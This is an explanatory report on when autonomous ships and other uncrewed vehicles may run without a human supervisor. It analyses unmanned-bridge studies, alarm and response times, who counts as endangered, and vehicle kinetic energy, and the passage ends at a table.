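# When autonomous vehicles may operate without human intervention: the test of whether anyone can be endangered

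## The question and the terms it needs

An autonomous vehicle steers itself, using computers to choose its course and speed and to avoid obstacles. In most operations a person still watches, on board or from a control room, ready to step in. When that person may stop watching is a practical question for shipowners, drone operators and mining companies, and a legal one for the authorities that approve their vehicles. A common answer is that no one needs to watch a vehicle where it can't hurt anyone, and the usual example is the open sea.

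In shipping, the classification society ABS (2026), which surveys ships against technical standards, announced a joint study on 16 June 2026 with three Korean companies: the shipowner Polaris Shipping, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, and Avikus, a maker of navigation systems in the same group as the shipbuilder. The study concerns an ore carrier that can load 325,000 tonnes. Ten ships of that capacity, which Polaris ordered from the same shipbuilder in 2017, measure 340 metres by 62, according to Maritime Professional's *Polaris Orders 10 ‘Green’ VLOCs at Hyundai Heavy* (2017). The four partners want to let the crew leave the bridge, the room from which officers steer and keep watch, during ocean passages that meet set conditions, while remaining on the ship. This arrangement is called a conditionally unmanned bridge.

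Polaris will study how its ore carriers operate and derive figures from what crews do, including how long officers take to respond when something needs their attention. Avikus will define how its system should navigate while the bridge is empty and what equipment it needs. It will start from a product already on the market, software that sets the route and speed and follows them without the crew's help. *HMM and HD Hyundai's Avikus Sign Landmark Deal for Autonomous Navigation* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that by January 2026 Avikus had agreements to supply this software to more than 100 large ships. The shipbuilder will work out what has to change in the design of the vessel. ABS will review the whole concept for safety and compare it with present regulations. The study will end in a technical publication, which will not by itself allow any ship to sail with an empty bridge.

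The partners have not yet settled the conditions under which the bridge may be left unattended. ABS refers to "specific low-risk conditions" and gives open-ocean passage as an example, but does not specify a distance, traffic density or sea state. Polaris's chief operating officer, DoHoon Kim, says the company will use operational data to set numerical limits.

*B0* (Lehtovaara and Tervo, 2018), an older white paper for the engineering company ABB, shows what such a line could look like. Under the ordinary rule, at least one officer stays on the bridge whatever the conditions. The paper suggests that the officer could leave in deep water, good visibility and a low sea, with no ice and no other vessel or fixed object within 10 nautical miles (18.5 kilometres). The length of the absence would depend on the ship's speed. A ship's radar reaches at most 96 nautical miles, which a ship making 15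 knots covers in 6 hours 24 minutes. Allowing an hour for the officer to return and understand the situation leaves 5 hours 24 minutes during which the bridge may be empty. At 10 knots the figure is 8 hours 36 minutes.

That calculation treats everything else on the ocean as stationary. A second ship approaching head-on at 15 knots would meet the first after 3 hours 12 minutes, long before the officer was due back. Lehtovaara and Tervo therefore added automatic alarms that call the officer as soon as a vessel comes too close. So even this early scheme needed something to keep checking that the sea stayed empty after the officer left.

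The people behind these schemes mostly give reasons other than the absence of danger. Lehtovaara and Tervo argued that an officer who stares at a blank radar for a whole watch grows tired and reacts late when it matters. The Polaris study also tests whether the technology can reduce labour hours, according to The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*. The German project B ZERO aims for a bridge that can stay empty for up to eight hours. In Bernhard Schulte Shipmanagement's *Bernhard Schulte participates in the research and development project B ZERO*, the shipowner's head of autonomy, Lennart Swoboda, acknowledges that the system is for the open sea, where there is less traffic, while crews most need relief where traffic is dense. The developers are starting with the open sea because the problem is easier there.

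### The rule in three steps

The four partners in the Polaris study call a ship in mid-ocean "low-risk", but none has claimed that it can hurt nobody. The case suggests a simpler and stronger rule, that no person need supervise a vehicle that can endanger no one where it is. Ørnulf Jan Rødseth, a scientist at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF Ocean, came close to this rule in his lecture slides *Who will be first* (2022). He wrote that the total loss of an uncrewed ship may be acceptable, since no crew would die and, with no harmful substances on board, the environment would suffer little. He drew no conclusion about supervision from this, and in the same slides he thought it unlikely that larger ships would operate without a control centre on shore.

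In this report, human intervention means a person taking over, correcting or stopping a vehicle that is controlling itself. Supervision means a person watching the vehicle, or being on call for it, so that they can intervene if needed.

1. People supervise a vehicle that controls itself so that they can intervene before it hurts someone.
2. In this area, for as long as the vehicle is there, nobody is anywhere that it could hurt them.
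3. Therefore nobody need supervise it there.

The first step fits much of what supervisors do. Under the new international code for autonomous ships, crews on board and ashore should be able to interpret the system's outputs, verify its decisions and override it, according to Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026). Under the collision regulations, every ship keeps a lookout for a similar reason, to judge the situation and the risk of collision. But the conclusion follows only if the first step means that preventing harm to people is the *only* reason for supervision. An officer on watch also listens to the radio, where the first task, according to Lehtovaara and Tervo, is to find out whether a message affects the ship at all. Owners also have ships and cargoes to lose. Torsten Pedersen, who runs ship management for the container line CMA CGM's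 own fleet, says in The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill* that nobody will want an uncrewed ship stuck in the Pacific.

The second step is a factual claim about a place and a period of time. It has to cover everywhere the vehicle could reach, including after its steering fails, and stay true until supervision resumes. Somebody also has to know that it is true, from radar, a fence, a legal ban on entry or some combination of these.

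Whether a vehicle has a supervisor is a separate question from whether it has a crew. The ore carrier in the Polaris study would have a full crew but, for some hours, nobody on watch. Other vessels already operate with a supervisor and no crew. Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, describes Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre vessel that maps and inspects the seabed with nobody on board, while remote operators (qualified people who supervise or control a vehicle from somewhere else) run it from shore. In MarineLink's *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People*, the survey company Ocean Infinity uses the slogan "Uncrewed doesn't mean unattended." The rule is about the supervisor, but the crew also matters because the vehicle could hurt people on board.

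### Hazard, exposure, severity and risk

A loose roof tile above a pavement illustrates the four terms the rule depends on. The tile is a hazard, meaning something that could do harm. Exposure is the presence of people where the hazard could hurt them, here on the pavement below. Severity is how bad the harm would be, and a tile falling four storeys would do far more harm than a falling twig. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be.

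Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tile has one chance in 100 of falling this year, somebody is standing under it for one hundredth of the time (about 14 minutes a day), and half of the people it struck would die. The chance of a death this year is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/2, or one in 20,000. The owner can lower that chance by nailing the tile down or by closing the pavement with a barrier. If the barrier keeps everyone out, exposure is zero, so the chance of a death is also zero, however loose or heavy the tile is.

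The simple rule is attractive because it depends on exposure alone. If exposure is zero, nobody has to measure how often the navigation software makes mistakes, which is difficult, or how bad a collision would be. If exposure is merely small, both of these factors matter again, and for a ship they can be large. A loaded ore carrier that runs down a fishing boat may kill everyone on the boat.

The multiplication also assumes that the tile is no more likely to fall when somebody is underneath. The same assumption is often false for vehicles. Software can misjudge crossing traffic only when there is traffic, so its failures tend to happen when people are present, and a calculation that treats the two as independent will underestimate the risk.

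The barrier protects people but not a car parked under the tile. The rule in its plain form covers only danger to people. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), a voluntary code that the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted in May 2026, defines a hazard more broadly as a situation that could threaten human life, health, property or the environment.

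### Ships, gliders, rockets and trucks

The same question arises for several kinds of vehicle. At sea, MarineLink's *Autonomy Offshore* (2026) distinguishes among large autonomous ships, some of which still carry crews; small uncrewed boats that follow a programmed route or a remote operator's commands; and underwater vehicles, including gliders, which make long, slow survey voyages on very little energy. The smaller craft are advancing faster, in part because they usually stay in one country's waters and under its rules. On land and in the air, the question arises for drones, the rockets that launch satellites, and the driverless trucks that haul ore in mines. Regulators of these vehicles have often been more exact than shipping regulators in defining who may be near the vehicle and how anyone can tell.

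On a city street, people walk, cycle and drive within a few metres of any car, so nobody could plausibly claim that exposure is zero. At sea, nearly everyone is on a vessel or a fixed structure, so searching for people mostly means searching for objects that radar may detect from far away. Rødseth's slides compare typical figures.

| | Car | Ship |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed in transit | 100 km/h | 30 km/h |
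| Range at which it detects an obstacle | 50 m | 6,000 m |
| Time to react | 2 seconds | 12 minutes |
| Distance to base for communication | 500 m | 5,000 km |
| Number in the world | 1.3 billion | 96,000 |

The reaction times follow from the two rows above them. A ship at 30 km/h takes 12 minutes to cover 6,000 metres, and a car at 100 km/h takes just under 2 seconds to cover 50. "Time to react" is therefore the time between detecting a stationary obstacle and reaching it. If the obstacle is another ship approaching at the same speed, the 12 minutes fall to 6. That is still long enough to call a person, but there is never enough time to do so on a street. The table therefore supports two arrangements at sea: having nobody on watch because nobody is near, or having a person on call because there is time to call them. Rødseth argued for the second.

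Distance also counts against ships, because help may be days away. Rødseth, Nordahl and Hoem observed in *Characterization of autonomy in merchant ships* that ships are larger, slower and fewer than cars but that their accidents may have more severe consequences. They expected a ship on sea passage to be close to fully autonomous, except in very dense traffic or heavy weather, when it might need more support from operators. In their scheme, as in the Polaris study, the same ship may need more human help on some days than on others, even on the same ocean.

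### Rules about levels of risk

Regulators mostly ask how large a risk is and whether it is acceptable, and seldom make it a condition that nobody can be hurt. IMO judges an autonomous ship against the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, and its risk assessment covers the people on board, the environment and the ship itself. IMO also defines an intolerable risk as one that is neither negligible nor tolerable, so a risk can be above zero and still be allowed. The United States Coast Guard issued guidance on unmanned, autonomous and remotely controlled vessels on 1 June 2026, and The National Law Review's *The IMO Adopts the First Global Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) describes that guidance as risk-based too.

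The two kinds of test can give different answers for the same vessel. An uncrewed cargo ship with unreliable steering passes the simple rule if it is on an ocean with no one within a day's sailing, because there is nobody for it to hit. But its owner could hardly show that it is as safe as a conventional ship, because IMO also counts the loss of the ship. A thoroughly tested cargo ferry on a busy fjord fails the simple rule because people are near it on every crossing, but it might still satisfy IMO.

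## What counts as operating without human intervention

In its simple form, the rule concerns a vehicle that nobody supervises. But "autonomous" and "without human intervention" commonly describe several arrangements, some of which still have a person on duty. They differ in what the person does, who or what must notice trouble, and what happens if the person does nothing.

| Arrangement | What the person does | Who or what must notice trouble | If the person does nothing |
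| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant watch | Follows the vehicle all the time and decides when to step in | The person | Nobody corrects the vehicle's mistakes |
| On call | Does other things until an alarm sounds | Sensors and software | The vehicle faces a situation beyond its abilities |
| Optional override | Can take over, but has no duty to watch or to answer | Sensors and software | The vehicle should still be safe |
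| No means of intervention | Nothing, because no command can reach the vehicle | Sensors and software | It makes no difference |

Being on call counts as supervision, so the rule, read strictly, allows an owner to make human override optional, or to provide no means of intervention, wherever nobody is in danger. The schemes for the open sea keep much more human involvement than that. In the Polaris study and similar studies, the officer moves from a constant watch to being on call, and the ship's safety still depends on somebody coming when the alarm sounds.

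A ship can go through more than one of these arrangements in a day. Lehtovaara and Tervo distinguish what a vessel can technically do from how its crew is using it at a given moment. A ship fully equipped for an empty bridge is back under constant watch as soon as an officer takes over near a port.

### What "autonomous" means in drone law and in shipping

European drone law has the strictest definition of "autonomous". Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), an operation is autonomous if the drone flies "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". A drone that follows a stored route, avoids trees and lands by itself is therefore not autonomous if its pilot can take the controls. The definition does not require the drone to fly well, and other articles deal with safety. Drones under 25 kilograms can fly without prior permission if,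 among other conditions, the pilot normally keeps them in sight to steer them clear of people, aircraft and obstacles. A pilot who cannot intervene cannot steer the drone, so an autonomous flight will ordinarily need an authorisation, for which the operator must submit a risk assessment.

Shipping uses the word "autonomous" differently. *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* (Rødseth and Wennersberg, 2023) gives slightly reworded definitions from ISO/TS 23860, a vocabulary for autonomous ships that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022. Equipment is automatic if it can function without human control under specified conditions. It is autonomous if, under certain conditions, it is "designed and verified to be controlled by automation, without human assistance". Autonomous equipment may do exactly what automatic equipment does, but somebody has established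 that people can trust it under stated conditions.

The definition in IMO's MASS Code is similar to ISO's. In the Code, a process or piece of equipment is autonomous if it is designed and verified to determine its own control actions, under specified conditions, without human intervention. Control actions include gathering information, analysing it, making decisions and carrying them out, so the definition covers keeping a lookout as well as steering. The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) used ISO 23860 as one of its sources when it examined terms for the Code, according to its *Definitions of terminology of MASS and autonomous systems* (2024).

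IMO also defines "override", as taking over functions that are under autonomous or remote operation, so a function can be autonomous while a person stands ready to take it over. A cargo ship that steers itself while a captain ashore can stop it is autonomous under IMO's definition, but a drone that someone can stop remotely is not autonomous under the Commission's. Partly because readers cannot tell from the word alone whether anyone is on call, some bodies avoid it. Rødseth and Wennersberg note that the American engineering society SAE uses the term "driving automation" for cars, and the commission that regulates shipping on the Rhine uses "automated navigation".

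### Three ways to use one autopilot

Rødseth and Wennersberg kept the word "autonomous" and tried to define it exactly, using a ship's autopilot as their example. In open water with nothing ahead, they call the autopilot autonomous if the operator knows there is no chance of a collision for a sufficient time. In water with obstacles, they call it merely automatic, because the operator has to judge continuously whether it is still safe to leave it on. If the crew connects it to an anti-collision radar that raises an alarm early enough before any danger, they consider it autonomous until the alarm sounds, even among obstacles.

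The autopilot does the same job in all three cases. The open-water case resembles the rule about empty areas, but it also requires the operator to *know* that the water ahead is clear, and for how long. The radar case shows that the water need not be empty if the warning comes early enough. Empty water and an early warning are both useful because they give a person time to act.

Rødseth and Wennersberg conclude that autonomy has no levels, and that under given conditions a function is either autonomous or not. A ship has many functions besides navigation, such as producing power, keeping its balance and detecting fire, and each must be assessed separately. Fire protection may have to be autonomous for a whole voyage, and navigation only for parts of it. Engine rooms, unlike bridges, can already run without crew. A claim that a ship operates "without human intervention" is therefore incomplete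 unless it names the function and the conditions.

### The time a person needs and the warning a vehicle can give

How early is early enough? Rødseth and Wennersberg answer by comparing two times. The maximum response time, *T*<sub>MR</sub>, is the longest time a person needs to understand the situation and take control safely. The minimum deadline, *T*<sub>DL</sub>, is the shortest time ahead for which the automation can reliably predict that no person will be needed. People can safely leave the automation in control only while

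*T*<sub>DL</sub> > *T*<sub>MR</sub>

Both are worst cases. An operator who usually answers within 30 seconds but sometimes takes five minutes has a maximum response time of five minutes.

The response time depends on where people are and what they are doing. Rødseth and Wennersberg cite a laboratory study of automated driving by Lu, Coster and de Winter as an indication that seven seconds may be enough for a driver to take over a car. For an operator in a control centre ashore, they think less than a minute is very likely, though this is their judgement and not a measurement. They assume that each operator is responsible for at most six ships and passes difficult incidents to colleagues. An officer awake on or near the bridge would be about as quick. Because moving the crew ashore or to bed changes only the response time, they leave the crew's location out of the definition of autonomy.

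The inequality also explains why the automation has to alert a person before it reaches its limits. Suppose a navigation system works safely as long as visibility is above 3 nautical miles. If the alarm sounds only when visibility has fallen to 3 nautical miles, the deadline is already zero, and anyone not at the controls will respond too late. The alarm has to sound earlier, for example when visibility is 5 nautical miles and falling. Rødseth and Wennersberg call operation within this narrower set of conditions "constrained autonomy". Combining constrained autonomy with the two times gives them four modes, the last of which they consider unlikely for ships.

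| Mode | Who is in control | The two times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator exclusive | The person, perhaps with help from the automation | Both are zero |
| Operator assisted | The person, who must pay continuous attention but may step away briefly | The deadline is above zero but unknown; the response time is zero |
| Constrained autonomous | The automation, which alerts a person before one is needed | The deadline is longer than the response time |
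| Full autonomy | The automation, for the whole operation | The deadline is infinite |

Constrained autonomy is the on-call arrangement. The plain rule about empty areas needs something closer to full autonomy, with a deadline at least as long as the vehicle's stay in the area. This requires a lot of advance knowledge. If another ship could close the gap at 30 knots, ruling out any encounter during the eight hours that the B ZERO project aims for would require knowing the position of every vessel within 240 miles at the start. That is two and a half times the range of a ship's radar.

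A planned handover to a person is part of normal operation. The ISO vocabulary and the MASS Code use a separate term, fallback state, for the pre-planned condition a ship enters when it can no longer stay within its operational envelope, meaning the conditions in which its owner has approval to operate it. This might happen if nobody answered the alarm. Rødseth and Wennersberg point out that a fallback state need not be the safest possible state, as long as its risk is not intolerable.

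### A sleeping crew, an oncoming ship and a drifting boat

Rødseth and Wennersberg apply the inequality to a crew that goes to bed during an ocean passage, with no backup ashore. Their example response time is 20 minutes, so the automation would have to see at least 20 minutes ahead. They think this may be feasible on the open sea in fair weather with a good long-range radar.

If two ships approach head-on at 15 knots each, the gap between them closes at 30 knots, or 10 miles in 20 minutes. The alarm therefore has to sound while the other ship is still more than 10 miles away, which fits their view that a long-range radar could do the job.

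If a small boat with a dead engine is in the ship's path and radar first detects it at 4 nautical miles, a ship making 15 knots reaches it in 16 minutes. The crew needs 20 minutes to take control, so they would have control four minutes after the ship hit the boat. Rødseth's earlier slides gave a shorter typical detection range of 6,000 metres, or 3.2 nautical miles, which leaves 13 minutes.

A remote operator who needs one minute to respond easily passes both tests. The table gives the distance at which the alarm must sound, at the latest, for three response times. The hour in the last row is the response time that Lehtovaara and Tervo allow.

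| Who responds | Time needed | Oncoming ship | Drifting boat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote operator at a desk | 1 minute | 0.5 miles | 0.25 miles |
| Crew asleep on board | 20 minutes | 10 miles | 5 miles |
| Officer with an hour to return | 60 minutes | 30 miles | 15 miles |

These distances are too short in practice because they are measured to the moment of impact, and a person must take control while there is still time to avoid the collision. If a large ship needed six minutes to turn clear (an invented figure), the drifting boat would leave 10 minutes instead of 16, and the sleeping crew would need warning of the oncoming ship at 13 miles instead of 10. The remote operator would still have time to spare.

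The owner of the ship with the sleeping crew could fit a better radar, keep one person awake, or slow the ship down. Below 12 knots, it takes more than 20 minutes to cover 4 miles. Open water also helps, because there are fewer obstacles and the ship can detect most of them from further off. The extra time lets the person be further away or slower to respond, but somebody still has to come in each case.

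More time to respond does not help if the sensors miss a boat altogether, because no alarm sounds. The remote operator who needs one minute to respond then does no better than the sleeping crew. An officer looking out of the window might see the boat, but anyone who is only on call depends on the same sensors as the ship.

### Why few expect a ship that never needs anyone

Rødseth and Wennersberg give six reasons for doubting full autonomy at sea. Owners want to give a ship new instructions during a voyage. Lawyers broadly agree that a ship needs a captain somewhere with some control. Ships are expensive, so owners are unlikely to leave them unsupervised. It is doubtful that engineers can design a ship to run entirely without help under present rules. Parts eventually fail, and after most failures somebody has to repair or salvage the ship. If there is a control centre anyway, leaving the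 hardest situations to its operators is cheaper than automating them.

These reasons do not count equally against the rule. An owner who sends a ship a new destination once a day is not supervising it, and a captain's power to intervene could be an optional override. A salvage crew might arrive days after a breakdown without anyone having been on call. The value of the ship and the cost of automation are financial reasons to keep people involved even where nobody else is near. Only the doubt about design bears directly on safety. Rødseth and Wennersberg add that proving a fully autonomous system adequate for its task would itself be a complex problem.

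In the MASS Code, IMO acknowledges that operating a ship without any human interaction has limitations. Like Rødseth and Wennersberg, it wants crews and remote operators to have time to understand the situation before they take over. It calls for "ample time" but does not say how long that is or ask for the warning time to be compared with the response time.

Their claim that autonomy has no levels has had less effect. IMO still defines an autonomous ship as one that can operate independently of people "to a varying degree". Yildiz, Constapel and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Risk Assessment of a Periodically Unattended Bridge*, wrote that B ZERO allows up to "Degree Four" within its operational envelope. Degree Four is the top of IMO's earlier scale and describes ships that decide and act by themselves. Koskinen, Laarni and colleagues (2024) worked on a very similar bridge in Finland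 and, in *Towards a Vision of Bridge Zero*, placed it nearest to level 3 on a scale from 0 to 5. The automation in both projects navigates alone for a time and calls an officer when it cannot cope, but one group rated it at the top of its scale and the other near the middle.

Ugé and Hochgeschurz used a more elaborate scale in *Learning to Swim* (2021). They scored a ship's autonomy on crew, type of control, sea area, weather, traffic and the state of the ship itself, then plotted the scores as a polygon and took its area as the level. They admit that the area does not show which limits apply. A ship with moderate limits on everything can get the same score as one that copes with storms but not with traffic. Rødseth and Wennersberg's yes-or-no question is more useful to an officer deciding whether to leave the bridge on a particular night. Scales are better for describing how wide the range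 of conditions is in which the answer is yes.

### Bridges that may stand empty on conditions

"Conditionally unmanned bridge" is short for "a conditionally and periodically unmanned bridge", the term Lehtovaara and Tervo used. "Periodically" means that the bridge is empty only for a period, after which an officer returns. Two research projects have worked out possible conditions in more detail.

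The B ZERO project, led by the German research centre Fraunhofer CML, defined its conditions as a list of limits. Ugé and Hochgeschurz searched the literature, then sent a questionnaire to six project partners, four of them with nautical experience. Two online workshops with all the partners followed. This produced a preliminary set of 15 factors, each with a critical value at which the system calls an officer. For some factors, the officer must take over the watch at once. For others, the officer assesses the situation and may leave the system in control, for instance by choosing one of the manoeuvres it offers.

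| The system calls an officer when | The officer must |
| --- | --- |
| There are 50 metres of water or less under the keel | Take over |
| The wind reaches force 8, a gale | Take over |
| Traffic is heavy (the project had yet to define "heavy") | Take over |
| The ship is 12 minutes or less from an area marked for a human watch | Take over |
| Radar, GPS, steering gear, propulsion or another listed system fails | Take over |
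| Another ship will pass within 1.5 miles in 12 minutes or less, and the ship itself has to give way | Assess |
| Another ship will pass within 1.5 miles in 15 minutes or less, and the other ship has to give way | Assess |
| Radar loses a vessel within 12 miles that is not broadcasting its position | Assess |
| Visibility falls to 3 miles or less | Assess |

When planning the voyage, the crew also marks areas that are shallow, dangerous or under shore-based traffic control, and areas where it expects bad weather. An officer must be on watch in all of these. The captain and selected personnel may adjust many of the limits, because a roll that is critical for one type of ship may be harmless for another. Ugé and Hochgeschurz saw this freedom as a drawback because it leaves room for human error.

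The list allows other ships to be in sight, and the system should keep clear of them by itself. The officer comes when a vessel is about to pass too close, which the system should have prevented. Even the lowest class on the project's traffic scale allows up to four ships within 12 miles. The limits define what the system can handle, and "open sea" is shorthand for the places where those limits are usually met.

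Based on the response times above, an officer who is awake and a few decks away can probably reach the bridge and understand the situation within the 12 minutes. An officer who needs 20 minutes would take control eight minutes after the closest approach. These preliminary limits therefore suit a bridge left empty while the officers do other work on board, which is the purpose Fraunhofer CML gives for the project. The alarm would have to sound earlier for the whole crew to sleep.

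ECAMARIS, a project with Finnish public funding, defines its bridge as one that the crew can leave completely, for periods in open-sea conditions, to do other duties or to rest, including sleep. Koskinen and colleagues did not set numerical limits. In autumn 2023 they held a workshop with 11 people, three from the maritime industry and eight from research. Working in three groups, the participants first invented the worst empty bridge they could think of, then designed a better one and looked for obstacles to it. One group wanted the system to keep watch at least as safely as a human officer. Another wanted it to judge continuously whether changing course or speed would keep the ship safe or whether the system needed the crew.

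The participants agreed that the system must recognise its limits early enough to alert the crew, which is close to Rødseth and Wennersberg's condition without the arithmetic. Some feared a design in which the software decides everything and gives the crew no useful information, so that they no longer know who is in control. Most thought a ship with an empty bridge would not necessarily have to be controlled from shore. The workshop tested ideas rather than a ship, and Koskinen and colleagues wrote that many of the challenges seemed insurmountable for the time being. They recommended starting by giving the software full control only on the open sea and having it only advise the officers in other waters.

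Engineers commissioned B ZERO's sensors on the ship MOL Glide in 2021, according to Hoppe Marine's *Article about the commissioning carried out for the B-Zero project* (2021). The navigation system combined data from the ship's own radar, the positions that other ships broadcast, and extra cameras and short-range radars. Fraunhofer CML's *News 3.23* (2023) reports that the partners tested and validated everything they had developed in real test runs, and presented the results in September 2023. The newsletter doesn't report how long the bridge stood empty or how often the system called for an officer, so readers can't judge from it whether the alarms came early enough.

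Yildiz and colleagues, some of them from the project's own partners, calculated the risks with and without an officer on the bridge. They worked out how likely each component was to fail, then traced how such failures could lead to a collision or to the ship foundering in bad weather. Their combined estimate for collisions was about 7 in 10 million with the bridge empty and 12 in 10 million with an officer there. For foundering, it was about 8 in 10,000 with the bridge empty and 80 in 10,000 with an officer there.

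They explain the advantage by the number of barriers that must fail. On an ordinary bridge, an accident may need only the crew to fail, but with B ZERO both the system and the officer it calls have to fail. The better result for the empty bridge therefore depends on having an officer to call. It also depends on rough inputs, since the software's failure rates came from preliminary tests and expert opinion. Of the project's own components, the handover to the officer mattered most and was also the most likely to fail, at nearly 5 per cent. In *Quantitative risk assessment and risk control measure definition of a periodically unattended bridge*, Yildiz, Burmeister and Constapel (2025) later found that safety measures work best when they target failures that are both likely and connected to many others.

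Yildiz and colleagues estimated that the empty bridge was worse in one case. A collision after a blackout, when the ship loses all power, was about three times as likely with the bridge empty as with an officer on it. B ZERO's own systems also go down in a blackout, so the crew does not learn in time that another ship is on a collision course.

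## Who can be endangered, and by what kind of vehicle

The simple rule lets an owner drop supervision where a vehicle can hurt nobody, so applying it requires deciding who counts. A vehicle at sea can hurt people on board, in other craft or in the water, those who launch, tow or repair it, and those who come out to it after a failure. Some of them chose to be there and know the danger, while others do not know the vehicle exists. European drone law has an exact test for distinguishing these two groups.

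### Consent, briefing and attention

Under the European Commission's drone regulation, a person is "uninvolved" if they take no part in the operation or do not know the operator's instructions and safety precautions. A technician who helps with a flight but has had no briefing is therefore uninvolved.

EASA's *Who is an ‘uninvolved person’?*, a guidance page from the European Union's aviation safety agency, explains when a drone operator may treat someone as involved. The person must have explicitly agreed to take part, for instance by accepting that the drone will fly overhead. The operator must have told them what to do in an emergency, and they must be free to keep track of the drone and get out of its way. A notice on a concert ticket is not enough, because the operator has not obtained each person's agreement and cannot tell who has understood the risk.

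Consent matters for fairness, because people who know about a danger can accept it for themselves. Briefing and attention make injury less likely, because someone who is watching the drone and knows what to do can step aside. A steward who has consented and been briefed, but spends the concert checking tickets, therefore still counts as uninvolved. EASA also counts indirect danger. If a drone flies low over a car, the driver counts as uninvolved even if the drone never touches it, because the distraction could cause a crash.

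The Commission uses the term "controlled ground area" for ground where the operator can ensure that only involved persons are present. A falling drone could still kill a technician standing in such an area. The law allows this risk because its main purpose, according to *GM1 Article 2(18) Definitions*, guidance from the CAA, the British aviation regulator, is to protect people who are not part of the operation. A shipowner could likewise read "nobody" in the simple rule as "nobody uninvolved" or take it literally, and the choice matters most for the people closest to the vehicle.

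### People on board

The ore carrier in the Polaris study would sail with a full crew. They have agreed to serve on the ship and know it well, but an officer who is asleep or doing paperwork cannot follow its movements and would fail EASA's attention condition. The crew also cannot get out of the way of their own ship. The rule should therefore count them among the people who can be endangered on either reading. If the ship founders in bad weather while the bridge is empty, its crew are in danger even if nobody else is nearby. An owner who wants to leave the bridge of a crewed ship empty has to argue that the risk is low enough, because it cannot be zero.

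An uncrewed vehicle has nobody on board to endanger until somebody climbs in. On 8 June 2026 an Iranian drone brought down a United States Army helicopter off Oman. The Navy sent a Saronic Corsair, a 24-foot (7.3-metre) uncrewed boat, which picked up both soldiers, according to SlashGear's *How A High-Tech Boat Rescued Downed US Troops Overseas*. Human operators guided the boat throughout. If it had been allowed to run unsupervised because it carried nobody, that justification would have ended when the first soldier got in.

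### The people who launch, tow and repair

Two accidents in 2025, during US Navy tests of autonomous boats off California, show that these boats can endanger their support crews. On 23 June a support boat was towing an uncrewed craft out of Channel Islands Harbor. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson, who said the craft received an "inadvertent command" that started its engine, then accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Emergency responders recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. The spokesperson did not say whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command.

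Reuters reported on 20 August that the towed craft was made by BlackSea Technologies, and that the captain had been in the water. It also described a second accident some weeks later, in which an autonomous boat built by Saronic stalled during a test. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a BlackSea boat hit the side of the stalled boat, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters mentions no injuries. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and separate autonomy software.

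In the first accident, a cordon to keep strangers away would not have protected the captain, whose job required being a few metres from the craft. The accident also happened inside a marina during a tow, when nobody meant the craft to be driving itself. A claim that a vehicle endangers no one in its operating area does not cover the journey there and back.

Drone law would probably class the captain as involved, since he was taking part and had presumably been briefed. But a briefing offers little protection when a towed craft starts its engine without warning. Two accidents are too few to establish a rate, but I would expect support crews to be at high risk because they come close to the vehicle on every trip, while strangers do so only occasionally. The literal reading of the rule counts support crews and the lenient reading may not, which is a good reason to prefer the literal reading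 near harbours and support vessels.

### Strangers, castaways and rescuers

People in other craft are the clearest case of people who can be endangered. A fishing crew has not agreed to the risk or been briefed on it, and may be asleep or hauling nets, so any reading of the rule has to include them. EASA's example of the distracted driver also applies at sea, where a skipper who swerves to avoid an uncrewed craft may hit something else.

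Swimmers mostly stay near the shore, but a castaway can turn up wherever a ship or aircraft gets into trouble. They are as uninvolved as the fishing crew and much harder to find, because radar is unlikely to show a head above the water. The rule should count them however few they are. (Ships also have a duty to help them, which is a separate reason to keep a lookout.)

Rescuers and salvors are hard to account for because they may be far away when the vehicle fails and approach it only because it has failed. CHIRP, a British programme that collects confidential incident reports, warns that damaged uncrewed craft can behave unpredictably and may have moving parts or live electrical systems, so approaching one without knowing its design could be dangerous. It also points to a recent IMO decision that state-funded rescue services need not recover uncrewed vessels. This protects the services,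 but it may leave the craft adrift until a salvor or a curious passing crew approaches it.

Fires on larger ships can kill or injure the people who respond to them. Two shore-based firefighters died and six were injured in the fire on the cargo ship Grande Costa D'Avorio, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Shares Hard Lessons From Dali, Grande Costa D'Avorio, Titan and More*, and nine more were injured in an earlier fire on the Höegh Xiamen. Neither ship was autonomous. Responders would have one less reason to board a ship with no crew to save, but someone still has to deal with a ship that burns near a port.

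Salvors resemble involved persons because they are paid and trained and the owner can brief them, unlike a passing crew that does not know whether anyone is aboard. Someone on call ashore could protect both groups by shutting down the machinery and telling everyone nearby that the vessel is empty. Supervision is therefore useful even after a vessel fails where nobody was present.

### Nobody there, or nothing to fear

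A vehicle endangers no one if nobody is within its reach, or if it is too light and slow to hurt the people it meets. If safety depends on the area being empty, somebody has to keep checking it as people come and go. A designer could establish once that a vehicle is harmless, and its owner would then never need to know who was nearby.

The usual starting point for judging harmlessness is kinetic energy, the energy a body has because it is moving. It equals half the mass times the square of the speed:

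*E* = ½*mv*²

Kinetic energy is in joules when mass is in kilograms and speed is in metres per second. An underwater glider moves by making itself slightly heavier or lighter than the water, and its wings turn some of the sinking and rising into forward motion. It might weigh 50 kilograms and travel at 0.3 metres per second, which gives it a kinetic energy of ½ × 50 × 0.3², or about 2 joules.

| Vehicle | Mass | Speed | Energy | Roughly the same as |
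| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Underwater glider | 50 kg | 0.3 m/s | 2 joules | A 1 kg bag of sugar dropped from 23 cm |
| Small drone | 250 g | 19 m/s | 45 joules | The same bag dropped from 4.6 m |
| Ore carrier, counting only 325,000 tonnes of cargo | 325,000,000 kg | 7 m/s | 8 billion joules | The explosion of 2 tonnes of TNT |

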